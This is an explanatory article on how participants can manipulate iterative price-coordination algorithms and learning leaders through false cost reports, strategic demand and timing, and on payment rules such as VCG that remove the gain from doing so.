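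A planner can also use the rate at which each price changes as load moves. *Differentiable Electricity-Market Clearing for Gradient-Based Planning* (2026) provides a way to compute these rates and uses them to place 50 MW of data-centre load among six points on a grid, across 36 simulated hours. Some of the rates are zero, for instance when a fixed amount of load moves around a grid with no full power lines. There may be no single rate at the exact point where a power line reaches its limit, or where the next block of a generator's offer begins to set the price. The data-centre company in Brenner and colleagues' model profited by crossing such limits, so a method that relies on local rates could miss the most profitable manipulations.

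How quickly each side adapts can also decide who leads. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) studied organisations that deploy a predictive model while the people it classifies adapt to it. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers tailor their emails to that filter. If the operator retrains it every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers do better to anticipate how the filter will respond to their new emails. Zrnic and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, learning by both sides converges to the equilibrium in which the slower side leads.

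They also mention that drivers on ride-sharing platforms have sometimes logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to react to the apparent shortage, and logged back on when fares had risen.

By the same reasoning, a coordinator that updates its price every minute is the follower when an agent's owner revises its bidding rule once a week. The coordinator could take the lead by updating more slowly, but supply and demand would then stay out of balance longer. Leading also isn't always an advantage. For logistic regression, a standard classification method, Zrnic and colleagues showed that both sides can prefer the outcome in which the people being classified lead.

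### Letting the supplier go first

A designer can also write the order of play into the rules. *Double-Auction Mechanisms for Resource Trading Markets* does this for the network-capacity market in which efficiency loss reaches 100% when the supplier and the users all anticipate prices simultaneously. Each user names a payment p, and the supplier names a number β to indicate how willing it is to supply that user. As long as capacity is not exhausted, the user receives √(pβ) units and the supplier collects all of p, however low it sets β.

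If the supplier must announce β first, users can answer a low β with a low payment. A user who values each unit at c maximises c√(pβ) − p. The best payment is βc²/4, which buys βc/2 units, so the user pays c/2 per unit whatever β is. The supplier then expands until its marginal cost reaches c/2, which yields less than the efficient quantity, where marginal cost would equal c.

For example, let c be 1 and let marginal cost equal the quantity supplied. The supplier delivers 1/2 instead of 1, which reduces the surplus from 1/2 to 3/8, a loss of 25%. The loss is the same for any cost proportional to the square of the quantity. If cost is proportional to the cube, the loss is 12%, because marginal cost rises more steeply and the supplier stops closer to the efficient quantity.

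These figures assume that each user's value is proportional to the quantity it receives. Even then, some cost functions can bring the loss back towards 100%. For example, if nearly every unit costs 0.51 to supply and is worth 1 to the user, a supplier that receives 0.50 per unit will deliver hardly any.

### How a follower can steer the leader

A leader has to know how the follower will respond, but may be able to learn this only from the follower. If component 2 in the quantity game convinces component 1 that it has a job that needs exactly half a unit at any price, component 1's best choice is 1/4. Component 2 then gets 1/8, twice its payoff as an honest follower, and the two have swapped roles even though component 1 still moves first.

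A more extreme lie would earn component 2 more. It could claim it will take half a unit if component 1 buys nothing and a whole unit otherwise. Any purchase by component 1 would then push the price above 1 and lose money, so component 1 buys nothing. Component 2 gets half a unit at a price of 1/2, for a payoff of 1/4, without having to carry out the threat.

*Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) cites a theorem by Birmpas and colleagues that, in games with finitely many actions, the follower can misreport its payoffs to bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin value. That value is the most the leader can guarantee itself against the worst possible responses. In the quantity game the corresponding value is zero, which is what component 1 gets under the extreme lie.

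The follower keeps acting as its reported payoffs imply, so the leader is unlikely to detect the lie. Similarly, the coordinator in the two-component example could not tell when component 1 understated its cost.

The earlier results assumed that the follower knows the leader's payoffs. Chen and colleagues showed that the follower can find the best lie without this knowledge, by reporting various payoffs and observing how the leader commits. The number of reports it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the game. In their model, the leader mistakenly treats each report as coming from a new follower, which is plausible on platforms where accounts are easy to create. A coordinator that verified who owns each agent would make these experiments harder, but computing the leader's best defence is NP-hard, so it is probably impractical in large games.

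In the turn-by-turn games that Chen and colleagues studied in 2022, the follower can also compute its best false report quickly. In one of their examples, a false report raises the follower's payoff from 3 to 4.

When the leader learns from experience, the follower can mislead it through actions alone. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024) gives the following example, with the leader's payoff first in each cell.

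| | Follower plays b₁ | Follower plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a₁ | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| Leader plays a₂ | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

An honest follower always plays b₁. The leader learns that a₁ yields 0.3 and a₂ yields 0.2, so it settles on a₁ and the follower gets 0.1. If the follower answers a₁ with b₂ instead, the leader finds that a₁ yields only 0.1, so it moves to a₂ and the follower gets 1. The deception lowers the follower's payoff by 0.05 in each round in which the leader still tries a₁.

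The follower has to know the leader's payoffs to plan this. According to Yu and Chen, a follower that observes only its own rewards does best to respond honestly.

### Playing against a learning algorithm

A leader's commitment can work even if nobody announces it, because an opponent that learns from results will eventually adapt to it. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied repeated games between an optimiser, which plans ahead, and a learner, which runs a standard learning algorithm. If action i would have earned the learner r_{i,t} in round t, and the learner actually chose i_t, its regret after T rounds is

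max over i of Σ_t (r_{i,t} − r_{i_t,t}).

Regret compares the learner's total with what the best single action would have earned in the same rounds. A no-regret algorithm keeps this gap growing more slowly than T, so the average gap per round shrinks to zero. Swap regret makes a stricter comparison,

max over π of Σ_t (r_{π(i_t),t} − r_{i_t,t}),

where π is a rule that replaces each action with some other action every time the learner used it. A bidder may have no regret about its bids as a whole and still find that it should have bid 8 whenever it bid 10.

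Deng and colleagues proved that an optimiser that knows the payoffs can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. It repeats one mix of actions, shifted slightly from the Stackelberg commitment so that the intended response is strictly the learner's best. Any other response adds to the learner's regret, so other responses must become rare. The theorem assumes that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some other action or mix of actions always matches or beats. If the learner has such an action, there might be no shift that makes the intended response strictly best.

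The optimiser can do better than V against some learners. Many common algorithms, including multiplicative weights, are mean-based, meaning they nearly always play whichever action would have earned the most so far. Deng and colleagues exploit this in the game below, where the optimiser's payoff is listed first and 0.01 stands for a number that shrinks as the game gets longer.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
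|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants the learner to play Right while it plays Bottom itself. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle, and the Stackelberg value is zero.

If the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, the learner settles on Left during the first half. When the optimiser switches, Left has a total of 5, which turns negative within a few rounds. Middle has a total of −500 and takes the rest of the game to recover. Right therefore has the best total for nearly all of the second half, and the optimiser earns 2 in each of those rounds, an average of about 1 per round over the whole game.

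The learner's own total ends near zero. No single action played in every round would have earned more, so it has almost no regret. But in each of the roughly 490 rounds in which it played Right, Middle would have earned it 1, so its swap regret is about 490.

An optimiser cannot do this to a no-swap-regret learner. Whenever such a learner plays a particular action, that action has to be close to the best response to the optimiser's average behaviour over the rounds in which it is played, or the learner would have swap regret. The optimiser therefore earns at most about V per round on average, whichever action the learner plays. Deng and colleagues proved that V is also the limit against any no-regret learner if the learner has only two actions or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same constant.

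An optimiser capped at V can still gain by leading. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli show in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* that when two players both use no-swap-regret algorithms, at least one would gain by switching to its Stackelberg commitment in almost every game with no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

### From finite games to price updates

The coordinator's price update is a learning algorithm. If the coordinator's reward in each round is λ × (total demand − c), the ordinary update is a gradient step towards a higher reward. Gradient steps are a no-regret method if the price stays within fixed limits and the step size shrinks suitably as the run gets longer. With a constant step size, some regret per round can remain.

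Deng and colleagues' theorems cover two players with finite lists of actions, but a price can take any value in a range. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to players who choose from ranges and other convex sets with flat sides, provided each payoff is linear in either player's choice when the other's is fixed. An optimiser can still obtain its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner.

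The cap carries over only for learners with low "profile swap regret". The calculation splits the average record of play into pairs of choices, one for each player, and measures how much the learner would have gained by playing its best response within each pair. If several splits fit the same record, the definition uses the one with the smallest gain. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that keeping this regret low is necessary and sufficient to hold every optimiser to its Stackelberg value, and they give an efficient algorithm for doing so.

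A lone component that values every unit equally fits this framework, because its payoff is (value − λ) × quantity. For a single resource, the two-action theorem also applies, since any price between zero and a ceiling is equivalent to a mix of the two. The cap helps the coordinator little here, because a lone component can demand slightly less than the capacity in every round and pay nothing. Its Stackelberg value is therefore the value of the whole resource at a price of zero.

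The two-action argument fails with two resources. If both prices are halfway to their ceilings, the pair could be a mix of "both low" and "both high", or a mix of "first low, second high" and "first high, second low". A no-regret guarantee is therefore not generally enough to establish the cap.

These theorems do not cover the two-component example because its private costs are curved and component 2 also responds to the price. Component 1 can still get its Stackelberg outcome by demanding 1/3 in every round. Whether it could gain more by varying its demand depends on whether it pays only the final price or each round's price.

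In games with curved payoffs, a learning leader may also find only a local optimum. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies leaders and followers that both improve by gradient steps, and defines equilibrium locally. In the quantity game, the leader's payoff has a single peak, so small steps would take the leader to 1/2. In an electricity market where prices jump, small steps might leave the leader well short of the best manipulation.

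### Leading without knowing the payoffs

An optimiser that does not know the learner's payoffs may be unable to reach its Stackelberg value. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any strategy the optimiser uses, some no-regret algorithm for the learner keeps the optimiser below its Stackelberg value in one of the games, by an amount that does not shrink as play continues. This happens because the learner's behaviour gives the optimiser too little information about which game it is in.

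Some learners reveal much more. If a learner has two actions and always shifts towards the better reply to the optimiser's last move, the direction of the shift shows which reply is better. The optimiser can then use binary search to find the point where the better reply switches. Mirror ascent, a family of methods that includes gradient ascent, reveals even more when the optimiser knows the exact method and its step sizes, because the size of each shift also gives information about the payoffs. Zhang and colleagues have the optimiser explore for a small part of the game and then commit to a strategy, chosen with enough margin that the learner still gives the desired response if the estimates are slightly off.

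The price update with a published step size reveals information in the same way. In the honest run of the two-component example with γ = 1/2, the price goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. Component 1 can divide each change by γ to find that total demand exceeded capacity by 1 and then by 0.5. It then subtracts its own demand from the total and learns that component 2 asked for 1 unit at a price of 0 and 0.75 at a price of 0.5. If it assumes that component 2's demand is linear in the price, these two points give 1 − λ/2, and it can calculate that its own best demand is 1/3. Component 1 learns all this while behaving honestly, so the coordinator has nothing to detect.

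With more components, the same subtraction gives their combined demand, which is enough to predict the price. Adding random noise to the price would slow the calculation, but component 1 could average over more rounds. Zhang and colleagues' result for mirror ascent allows for noise, including noise the learner adds on purpose to hide its payoffs.

An optimiser can also learn quickly how a gradient-based learner will respond, because these learners adapt quickly. Brown and colleagues point out that online gradient descent has low regret over every stretch of the game as well as overall, so it soon responds when the other side changes its behaviour. The optimiser can therefore try one commitment after another and soon see the response to each. Mean-based learners give old rounds as much weight as new ones, so each trial may have to outweigh the entire history before the response changes. Brown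 and colleagues constructed games in which an optimiser needs exponentially many rounds to find its Stackelberg strategy against such a learner.

A leader can also offer a follower part of its own payoff in exchange for a particular response, and learn the follower's preferences from whether it accepts. *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* (Srisawad, Branke and Tran-Thanh, 2025) studies a follower that weighs several goods in proportions the leader does not know. Each acceptance or refusal narrows down the possible proportions. One of the paper's policies, which accounts for the future value of this information, converges to the best offer if the game is repeated forever.

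The follower accepts only if the offer leaves it at least as well off as its usual response, so both sides can gain. In a market with a shared price, some of that gain may come at the coordinator's expense. If one component pays another to demand less, the price falls for both and the coordinator collects less.

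## Steering a price while it is being computed

Price updates usually take many rounds, and in many schemes the coordinator allocates the resource only at the final price. A component is therefore not bound by what it demands in earlier rounds, but those demands change the price that the other components respond to next. *DLMP-based Coordination Procedure for Decentralized Demand Response under Distribution Network Constraints* (2020) warns that in local power grids, companies that manage flexible electricity use might exploit this by sending false consumption plans to manipulate the final prices.

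### Converging to the wrong price

In the two-component example, let γ be 1/2 and start the price at 1, where two honest components would already be in balance. Component 2 answers honestly with 1 − λ/2. Component 1 asks for 1/3 in every round, its best constant demand. The price update becomes

λ_new = λ + ½(1/3 + 1 − λ/2 − 1) = ¾λ + 1/6.

| Round | Price λ | Component 1 asks for | Component 2 asks for | Excess over capacity |
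|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.500 | −0.167 |
| 2 | 0.917 | 0.333 | 0.542 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 0.854 | 0.333 | 0.573 | −0.094 |
| 4 | 0.807 | 0.333 | 0.596 | −0.070 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 |

Each update moves the price a quarter of the remaining distance to 2/3, and after 13 updates it is within 0.01 of that value. The coordinator has run its program correctly, but the price has converged to the wrong value.

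Convergence proofs don't protect against this because they take each component's cost function as given. They guarantee a price that balances the resulting demands, whether or not those functions reflect the components' real costs. A component that could use exactly 1/3 of a unit would also request 1/3 every time, and then 2/3 would be the right price.

Manipulation can even help the price converge. With γ = 2, the price in the honest run jumps between 0 and 2 forever, as the opening section showed. If component 1 always asks for 1/3, total demand responds half as much to the price, and the same update brings the price to 2/3 in one step.

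Component 1 can reach 1/3 without working it out in advance. In *A Faithful Distributed Implementation of Dual Decomposition and Average Consensus Algorithms* (Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort, 2013), a component adjusts its demand by gradient steps on its own total cost, including its effect on the price. In the two-component example, that total is 3z² − 2z + 1, with slope 6z − 2. Starting from the honest demand of 1/2 with a step size of 0.1, component 1's demand would fall to 0.4, then 0.36, then 0.344, approaching 1/3. A component that learns by trial and error could follow a similar path.

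### Learning the others' demand from the price

To follow that slope, component 1 needs to calculate how the final price depends on its own demand. As the previous section showed, it can do this from two rounds of an honest run if it has γ and c. It divides each price change by γ to get the excess demand, then uses that to work out component 2's demand.

Keeping γ and c secret would not help much. Suppose component 1 asks for 1/2 when the price is 1, and the price does not change. It then cuts its demand by 1/6, to 1/3, and the price falls by 1/12, so γ must be 1/2. It asks for 1/3 again, and this time the price falls by only 1/16. The difference of 1/48 must come from component 2, and since γ is 1/2, component 2 must have asked for 1/24 more when the price was 1/12 lower. Component 2's demand therefore rises by half as much as the price falls. Since the price was steady at 1 when component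 1 asked for 1/2, component 1 can conclude, without knowing c, that the final price will be twice its own demand.

The component has to depart from its honest demand at least once. An honest component changes its demand only when the price changes, so it can't separate its own effect on the price from everyone else's unless it knows γ.

Schemes in which components exchange messages directly leak more, because the messages concern individuals and not just totals. *On Privatizing Equilibrium Computation in Aggregate Games over Networks* (2019) gives an example with five competing firms, where an attacker who controls one firm can work out the other four firms' cost functions, up to a constant, from the messages it observes. *Privacy-Preserving Peer-to-Peer Energy Trading via Hybrid Secure Computations* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) considers a market where households trade electricity with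 one another, and an observer who knows the step sizes can infer a household's private preferences from only two rounds. Liu and colleagues encrypt the messages to prevent this. But component 1 needs only the price that the coordinator broadcasts to everyone, which encryption would not hide.

A coordinator can also broadcast less information. *Iterative Mechanisms for Electricity Markets* (Pu and Garcia, 2016) describes a market in which the operator tells each participant privately how its own schedule and payment have changed. With more than two participants, this prevents any of them from learning about the others' costs, but the operator can no longer coordinate everyone with one public number.

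### Disguised cost functions

A constant demand would look suspicious, so component 1 can respond to each price as if it had a false cost, such as the halved cost described earlier. Another false cost it could use is (z − 2/3)². It then minimises (z − 2/3)² + λz and asks for 2/3 − λ/2. Total demand is 5/3 − λ, so the price settles at 2/3 and component 1 gets 1/3, as before.

With γ = 1/2 and a starting price of 1, component 1 now requests 0.167, 0.25, 0.292 and so on, raising its demand as the price falls. The price approaches its limit at the same speed as in an honest run, with the distance halving each round. A component that really had no use for more than 2/3 of a unit would send the same messages, so the coordinator can't distinguish the two by testing the messages, however many rounds it records.

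Many other false costs would work as well, as long as they make the last bit of resource appear to be worth 2/3 when component 1 has 1/3 of a unit. Its true value there is 4/3.

Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016) proved a general version in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*. It applies to consensus-based optimisation, in which computers on a network (nodes) each have a function and agree on one number that minimises the sum of those functions. Each node repeatedly averages its estimate with its neighbours' and then takes a step that lowers the value of its own function. Suppose two honest nodes have the functions x² and (x − 1)², and a third is set up to make all three settle on 2. The honest nodes' functions have slopes of 4 and 2 at x = 2, so the third node needs a function with a slope of −6 there, such as (x − 5)², to make the slopes sum to zero. If it follows the algorithm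 with that function, all three nodes converge to 2.

The theorem covers every algorithm that finds the best answer when all nodes are honest, as long as the nodes' costs could be any convex functions with bounded slopes. Under such an algorithm, one node can steer the rest to any value undetected, because an honest node could have had the cost function it pretends to have. Sundaram and Gharesifard assume the attacker knows everyone's private functions. A self-interested buyer needs less information but has less freedom. Component 1 can bring the price to any level from 0 to 2, but it has to pay that price for what it takes, so most of those levels would leave it worse off.

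Sundaram and Gharesifard also offer a defence in which each node ignores a few of the highest and lowest estimates among its neighbours. If the network is well enough connected, the honest nodes end up between the lowest and highest of their individually preferred values, whatever the attackers do. They may miss the best answer even when everyone is honest. The defence is hard to transfer to prices. A coordinator can't ignore an unusual demand, because meeting it still uses up capacity, and with only two components it can't tell which demand is unusual.

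A coordinator can be helped by knowledge that doesn't come from the messages. Suppose it knows that component 1's true cost is k(z − 1)² and that k is at least 0.8. Component 1 can no longer report half its true cost, but it can claim k = 0.8. The price then settles at 0.889, component 1 gets 0.444, and its total cost is 0.704 instead of the 0.75 it would have if it reported honestly. Even though the coordinator knows the cost to within 20%, component 1 keeps more than half of the gain from unrestricted lying.

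In recent work, researchers in distributed optimisation have largely accepted that detection will fail. In *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks*, Zhong and Angeli (2025) let agents choose any false cost function before the run starts. They note that this can hardly be detected, and use payments to remove the motive for it. They also cite a 2017 payment scheme for ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers), a method related to dual decomposition that adds a penalty for breaking the shared limit.

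The same problem arises when separate owners train a machine-learning model together. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) studies agents that each hold private data and repeatedly adjust a common model to reduce their own errors. An agent can pull the model towards its own data by multiplying all its adjustments by a factor *a* > 1. This agent is also acting as if it had a different cost function, since an honest agent whose errors mattered *a* times as much would make the same adjustments.

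In their simplest case, N agents estimate the average of their N individual means. Let d be the distance between one agent's mean and the overall average. If that agent exaggerates by a factor of a, its own squared error eventually falls from d² to d²N²/(a + N − 1)², while the group's average squared error rises by d²(a − 1)²/(a + N − 1)². With ten agents and a = 2, the agent's error falls by 17% and the group's average rises by less than 1% of d². With a = 11, the agent's error falls by 75% and the group's average rises by 25% of d². As with small cuts in demand, mild exaggeration helps the agent considerably and harms the group little. But a buyer gains by understating its needs, whereas an agent in joint training gains by overstating them.

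*Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization* (Chen, Egerstedt and Wang, 2025) describes an electric-car driver who wants cheap power after midnight. The driver understates household consumption for the evening and overstates it for the night. The algorithm therefore moves another car's charging to the evening, and the price after midnight falls.

They argue that false inputs of this kind are a more practical way to manipulate the result than tampering with intermediate messages, because only the final result counts and an agent can rarely judge during the run how a changed message will affect it. That seems right for complicated networks. But with a single price and a known update, component 1 can easily predict the effect, and its constant demand requires no judgement during the run. Their remedy is to add random noise to the messages, so that one agent's lie has little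 influence on the others, though this makes the result somewhat less accurate.

### Waiting for the last round

A component may be able to do much better than 1/3 if it knows when the process will stop. Suppose the coordinator always makes ten updates and then collects final demands at the last price. If those demands exceed capacity, the coordinator subtracts the same amount from each, as Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort do to make the division feasible.

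The price starts at 1, and component 1 demands nothing until it has fallen to 0.056. At that price, component 2 demands 0.972. In the final round component 1 demands the whole unit, so demand exceeds capacity by 0.972 and each component's allocation is cut by 0.486. Component 1 gets 0.514 of a unit and pays 0.029 for it. Its total cost is 0.265, compared with 0.667 for the best constant demand and 0.75 for reporting its demand truthfully.

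Component 2 also gains, because it too gets about half a unit for almost nothing, and the division is nearly efficient. The coordinator bears the loss. If it accepted requests for more than its capacity, component 2 would lose too, since component 1 could request two units and get nearly the whole resource.

The trick works because total demand doesn't have to match capacity at the final price. Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort's coordinator computes an upper and a lower bound on the best possible total private cost and stops when the two are close, rather than after a fixed number of rounds. After component 1's late jump, the bounds would be about 0.50 and 0.06, so the process would continue and the price would rise again. If the coordinator allocates only when demand matches capacity, the relation λ = 2z_1 holds whatever component 1 did in earlier rounds, so its best result is again 1/3 of a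 unit at a price of 2/3.

A market that has to clear every 30 seconds can't always wait for supply and demand to balance, so it needs a deadline, and a component may be able to stall until then. *Real-Time Peer-to-Peer Energy Trading for Multi-Microgrids* (2025), a design for trading among small local grids, suggests strict deadlines for submitting quantities, penalties for delivering a different quantity from the one reported, and limits on how much a quantity may change between rounds.

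Limiting how much a component can change its demand each round reduces the gain from a late jump but doesn't remove it. If component 1 can raise its demand by at most 0.1 per round, it can hold its demand at 0.3 until the price settles at 0.6, then raise it to 0.4. After the equal cut it gets 0.35, for a total cost of 0.633. If it instead holds at 0.25 and spreads the rise over the last two rounds, its total cost is 0.606, because the price lags behind its demand.

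The same design relies on a "volume-price trade-off": a seller who holds back supply to raise the price also sells less. Buyers face this trade-off too, but it did not stop component 1 from steering the price, because its payment fell by more than its private cost rose.

Auction designers have more experience with late jumps. In a clock auction, the auctioneer raises the price in steps until demand no longer exceeds supply. Most clock auctions have an activity rule, which *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as a ban on bidding for few items early and expanding rapidly later. In the simplest version, a bidder may never raise its demand, so a bidder that wants 10 licences at the end must have asked for at least 10 from the start, which helped push up the price.

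A coordinator whose price can also fall needs a more flexible rule, since honest components ask for more when the price drops. Economists use a consistency test called revealed preference. *On the Economic Efficiency of the Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2015) gives a version for packages of goods. For a single resource, it requires that if a component asked for z at price λ and for z′ at price λ′, then

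(λ′ − λ)(z′ − z) ≤ 0.

The test requires that demand never rise with the price. The same paper notes that, in its general form, the test admits only bids that fit some "virtual" valuation. This stops a component from contradicting its earlier bids during the run, but not from lying consistently. For example, a component passes if it bids as though its cost were (z − 2/3)², or if it always demands 1/3.

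The late jump in the example also passes the activity rule. Component 1 asked for nothing while the price was 0.075 or more and for a whole unit at 0.056, as an honest component would if every unit were worth 0.06 to it. So when the price is falling, an operator that uses an activity rule still has to check that the final demands balance. Pu and Garcia use both. Their operator removes any participant whose reports so far don't all fit a single convex cost function, and it stops only when the schedule is close to optimal for the latest reports.

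Some auctions add a round of final bids after the price has stopped rising, which lets bidders conceal their intentions until the end. *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2023) calls this bid-sniping. It cites an analysis of the UK's 4G auction in which Ausubel and Baranov compared activity rules by how much a bidder would have to raise its final bid to be sure of keeping what it had won so far. Combining two rules that tie final bids to earlier ones reduced the opportunities for sniping the most.

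An activity rule that covers only some bids may let bidders seek a deal without risk. *The Combinatorial Multi-Round Ascending Auction* (2022) analyses a format in which each bidder states a main demand at the current price and may add bids for other quantities. Under the activity rule, these additional bids don't limit what the bidder can do later. A bidder can therefore keep its main demand high while offering to settle for half the supply at a price of zero. If its rival makes the same offer, the auction can end at once. If not, the bidder has lost nothing. Under a stricter rule, a bidder that lowered its demand in the hope of a deal would be limited to smaller quantities for the rest of the auction.

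### When the component's model is wrong

Activity rules do little to stop a bidder from understating its demand from the start. *Optimal Strategy against Straightforward Bidding in Clock Auctions* (Zeroual, Akian and colleagues, 2025) models France's 2020 sale of 5G frequencies, in which bidders could never raise their demand. The rivals in the model take prices as given and ask in each round for the quantity that would be best for them if the auction ended there. One optimal strategy for a bidder that knows the rivals' values is to work out the price at which they would leave it each possible quantity, choose the best combination of price and quantity, and ask for that quantity in every round. This is the same approach as component 1's constant demand, and it complies with the activity rule because the bidder's demand never rises.

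A bidder that knows only the distribution of its rivals' values does almost as well as a fully informed one. Zeroual and colleagues simulated 10,000 auctions for each of several assumptions about rivals' values, using the French auction's 11 blocks of frequencies and its starting price. When rivals' values followed a uniform distribution, honest bidding earned about 88% of what a fully informed bidder earned. The best strategy for a bidder that knew only the distribution earned 94% to 95%, which closed about half of the gap between honest and fully informed bidding.

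In the two-component example, the damage from a mistake depends on what component 1 gets wrong. Suppose it estimates component 2's demand from an honest run that starts at a price of zero, but uses the wrong γ. If it takes γ to be 1/4 instead of 1/2, it overestimates how sharply component 2 responds and asks for 0.4. If it takes γ to be 1, it concludes that component 2 demands half a unit at any price. It then expects the price to collapse as soon as it asks for slightly less than half, so it might ask for 0.49.

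| Component 1's mistake | What it does | Its total cost | Its cost if honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Asks for 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Takes γ to be 1/4 | Asks for 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Takes γ to be 1 | Asks for 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Expects ten updates, but the coordinator stops once demand is within 0.05 of capacity | Asks for nothing and waits | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Doesn't know that a shortage costs component 2 three times as much | Asks for 1/3 | 1.11 | 0.94 |
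| Doesn't know that a shortage costs component 2 three times as much | Answers for the false cost (z − 2/3)² | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Component 1 can misjudge the step size by a factor of two in either direction and still do better than if it were honest. But if it misjudges the stopping rule and the coordinator stops after nine updates, one round before component 1 planned to make its real request, it gets nothing. A coordinator that varied its stopping time unpredictably would make waiting to make the real request risky, but it would not discourage steady understatement.

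The last two rows show another advantage of a disguised cost function. When component 2 needs the resource more than expected, holding component 1's demand constant at 1/3 drives the price up to 2, and component 1 would have done better using its true cost function. With the disguised cost function, component 1 cuts its demand to 1/6 as the price rises, which brings its total cost within 0.01 of the lowest it could have achieved.

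A manipulator may also wrongly assume that everyone else is honest. Zeroual and colleagues proved that their bidder's expected gain does not fall if its rivals ask for less than price-takers would, for instance because they use the same strategy. The proof assumes that high demand in one round makes high demand in the next more likely.

The coordinator may do much worse. If both components ask for 1/3 in every round, demand never reaches capacity and the price falls to zero. Each component's total cost is 0.44, well below the 0.67 it was aiming for, but a third of the resource lies idle and the combined private cost is 0.89 instead of 0.5. If both instead respond to the price as though their cost were (z − 2/3)², the price settles at 1/3 and each gets half a unit, which is the efficient division. Using a false cost is harder to detect than making a fixed request, but it wastes less of the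 resource in this case because both components still respond to the price.

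## Payments that remove the gain from manipulation

A coordinator can make it unprofitable to report a false cost even if it cannot tell false costs from true ones. It still updates prices to find the division, but it no longer charges every unit at the final price.

### Charging each component for its effect on the others

William Vickrey proposed a payment rule of this kind for auctions in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended it in the early 1970s. A Groves payment for component i is

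p_i = (sum of the other components' private costs) + k_i,

where k_i is any amount that component i cannot affect. Component i's total is then its own private cost, plus everyone else's, plus a constant. It can lower that total only by lowering the combined private cost, so the division that suits it best is the efficient one.

The best-known version is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment. It sets k_i to minus the lowest combined cost the others could reach without component i, so the component pays exactly the extra cost that its presence imposes on them. In the two-component example, component 2 bears no cost when component 1 is absent, so component 1 pays component 2's private cost, (z_2 − 1)².

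| | Price per unit, honest | Price per unit, claims (z − 2/3)² | VCG, honest | VCG, claims (z − 2/3)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1's share | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Private cost | 1/4 | 4/9 | 1/4 | 4/9 |
| Payment | 1/2 | 2/9 | 1/4 | 1/9 |
| Total | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/9 |

The lie still reduces the payment, from 1/4 to 1/9, but component 1's private cost now rises by more than the payment falls. Component 1 ends up 1/18 worse off, which is the amount the lie adds to the combined private cost.

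Tanaka and colleagues show that the VCG payment is the integral of λ(x) from zero to component i's actual share, where λ(x) is the price that would balance supply and demand if component i received x. In the example, λ(x) is 2x and the share is 1/2, so the payment is 1/4. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, describe the same rule for whole units. A bidder pays for its third unit the price that would have cleared the market if it had asked for only three. Giving up its fourth unit doesn't make the first three cheaper, which removes the reason to ask for less than it wants.

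The two rules give nearly the same payments when each component is small. With N identical components, as in the earlier example, each pays 1/2 at the ordinary price and 1/2 − 1/(4(N − 1)) under VCG. The VCG payment is 0.25 with two components, 0.472 with ten and 0.4975 with a hundred.

### When the components run the algorithm themselves

In the textbook scheme, every component sends its whole cost function to the coordinator, which computes the division and the payments. Tanaka and colleagues object that the coordinator has to solve the entire problem alone, the components lose their privacy, and some of them may not know their own cost function well enough to write it down. The researchers therefore studied payments for algorithms that the components run themselves, in which a component can replace the prescribed steps with any other program.

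Their first theorem, which they credit to earlier researchers, states that Groves payments are sufficient. If the prescribed steps lead to the efficient division, no component gains by departing from them while the others follow them. The theorem also requires that the result stay feasible when a single component departs from the steps. In the two-component example, the coordinator can ensure this by adjusting the final demands until they add up to capacity.

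The second theorem is that Groves payments are also necessary, provided the components' possible costs include every quadratic function. The proof is by contradiction. If k_i depended on component i's own messages, one message would carry a smaller charge than another. For some quadratic cost function, the efficient division would then be better than the alternative by less than the difference in charges, and a component with that cost would send the message with the smaller charge. To get both efficiency and honesty, a coordinator can therefore choose only k_i. Charging the final price for every unit fails because it does not fit the formula.

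The third result covers real runs, which stop after finitely many rounds and so produce only approximate divisions and payments. If a run ends with a combined private cost δ above the minimum, an honest component's total is the minimum plus δ plus k_i. Any other behaviour also ends in a feasible division, whose combined cost cannot be below the minimum, so a component can gain at most δ by lying. More rounds can make δ arbitrarily small, a property that Tanaka and colleagues call asymptotic incentive compatibility.

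The limit on the gain from lying can shrink quickly as the coordinator runs more rounds. One example is the variant in which a shortage costs component 2 three times as much, with γ = 1/2 and a starting price of zero. If the coordinator stops after one round and adjusts the demands equally, the combined cost is 1 instead of 3/4, so a lie might gain up to 0.25. The limit is below 0.01 after five rounds and below 0.0002 after ten.

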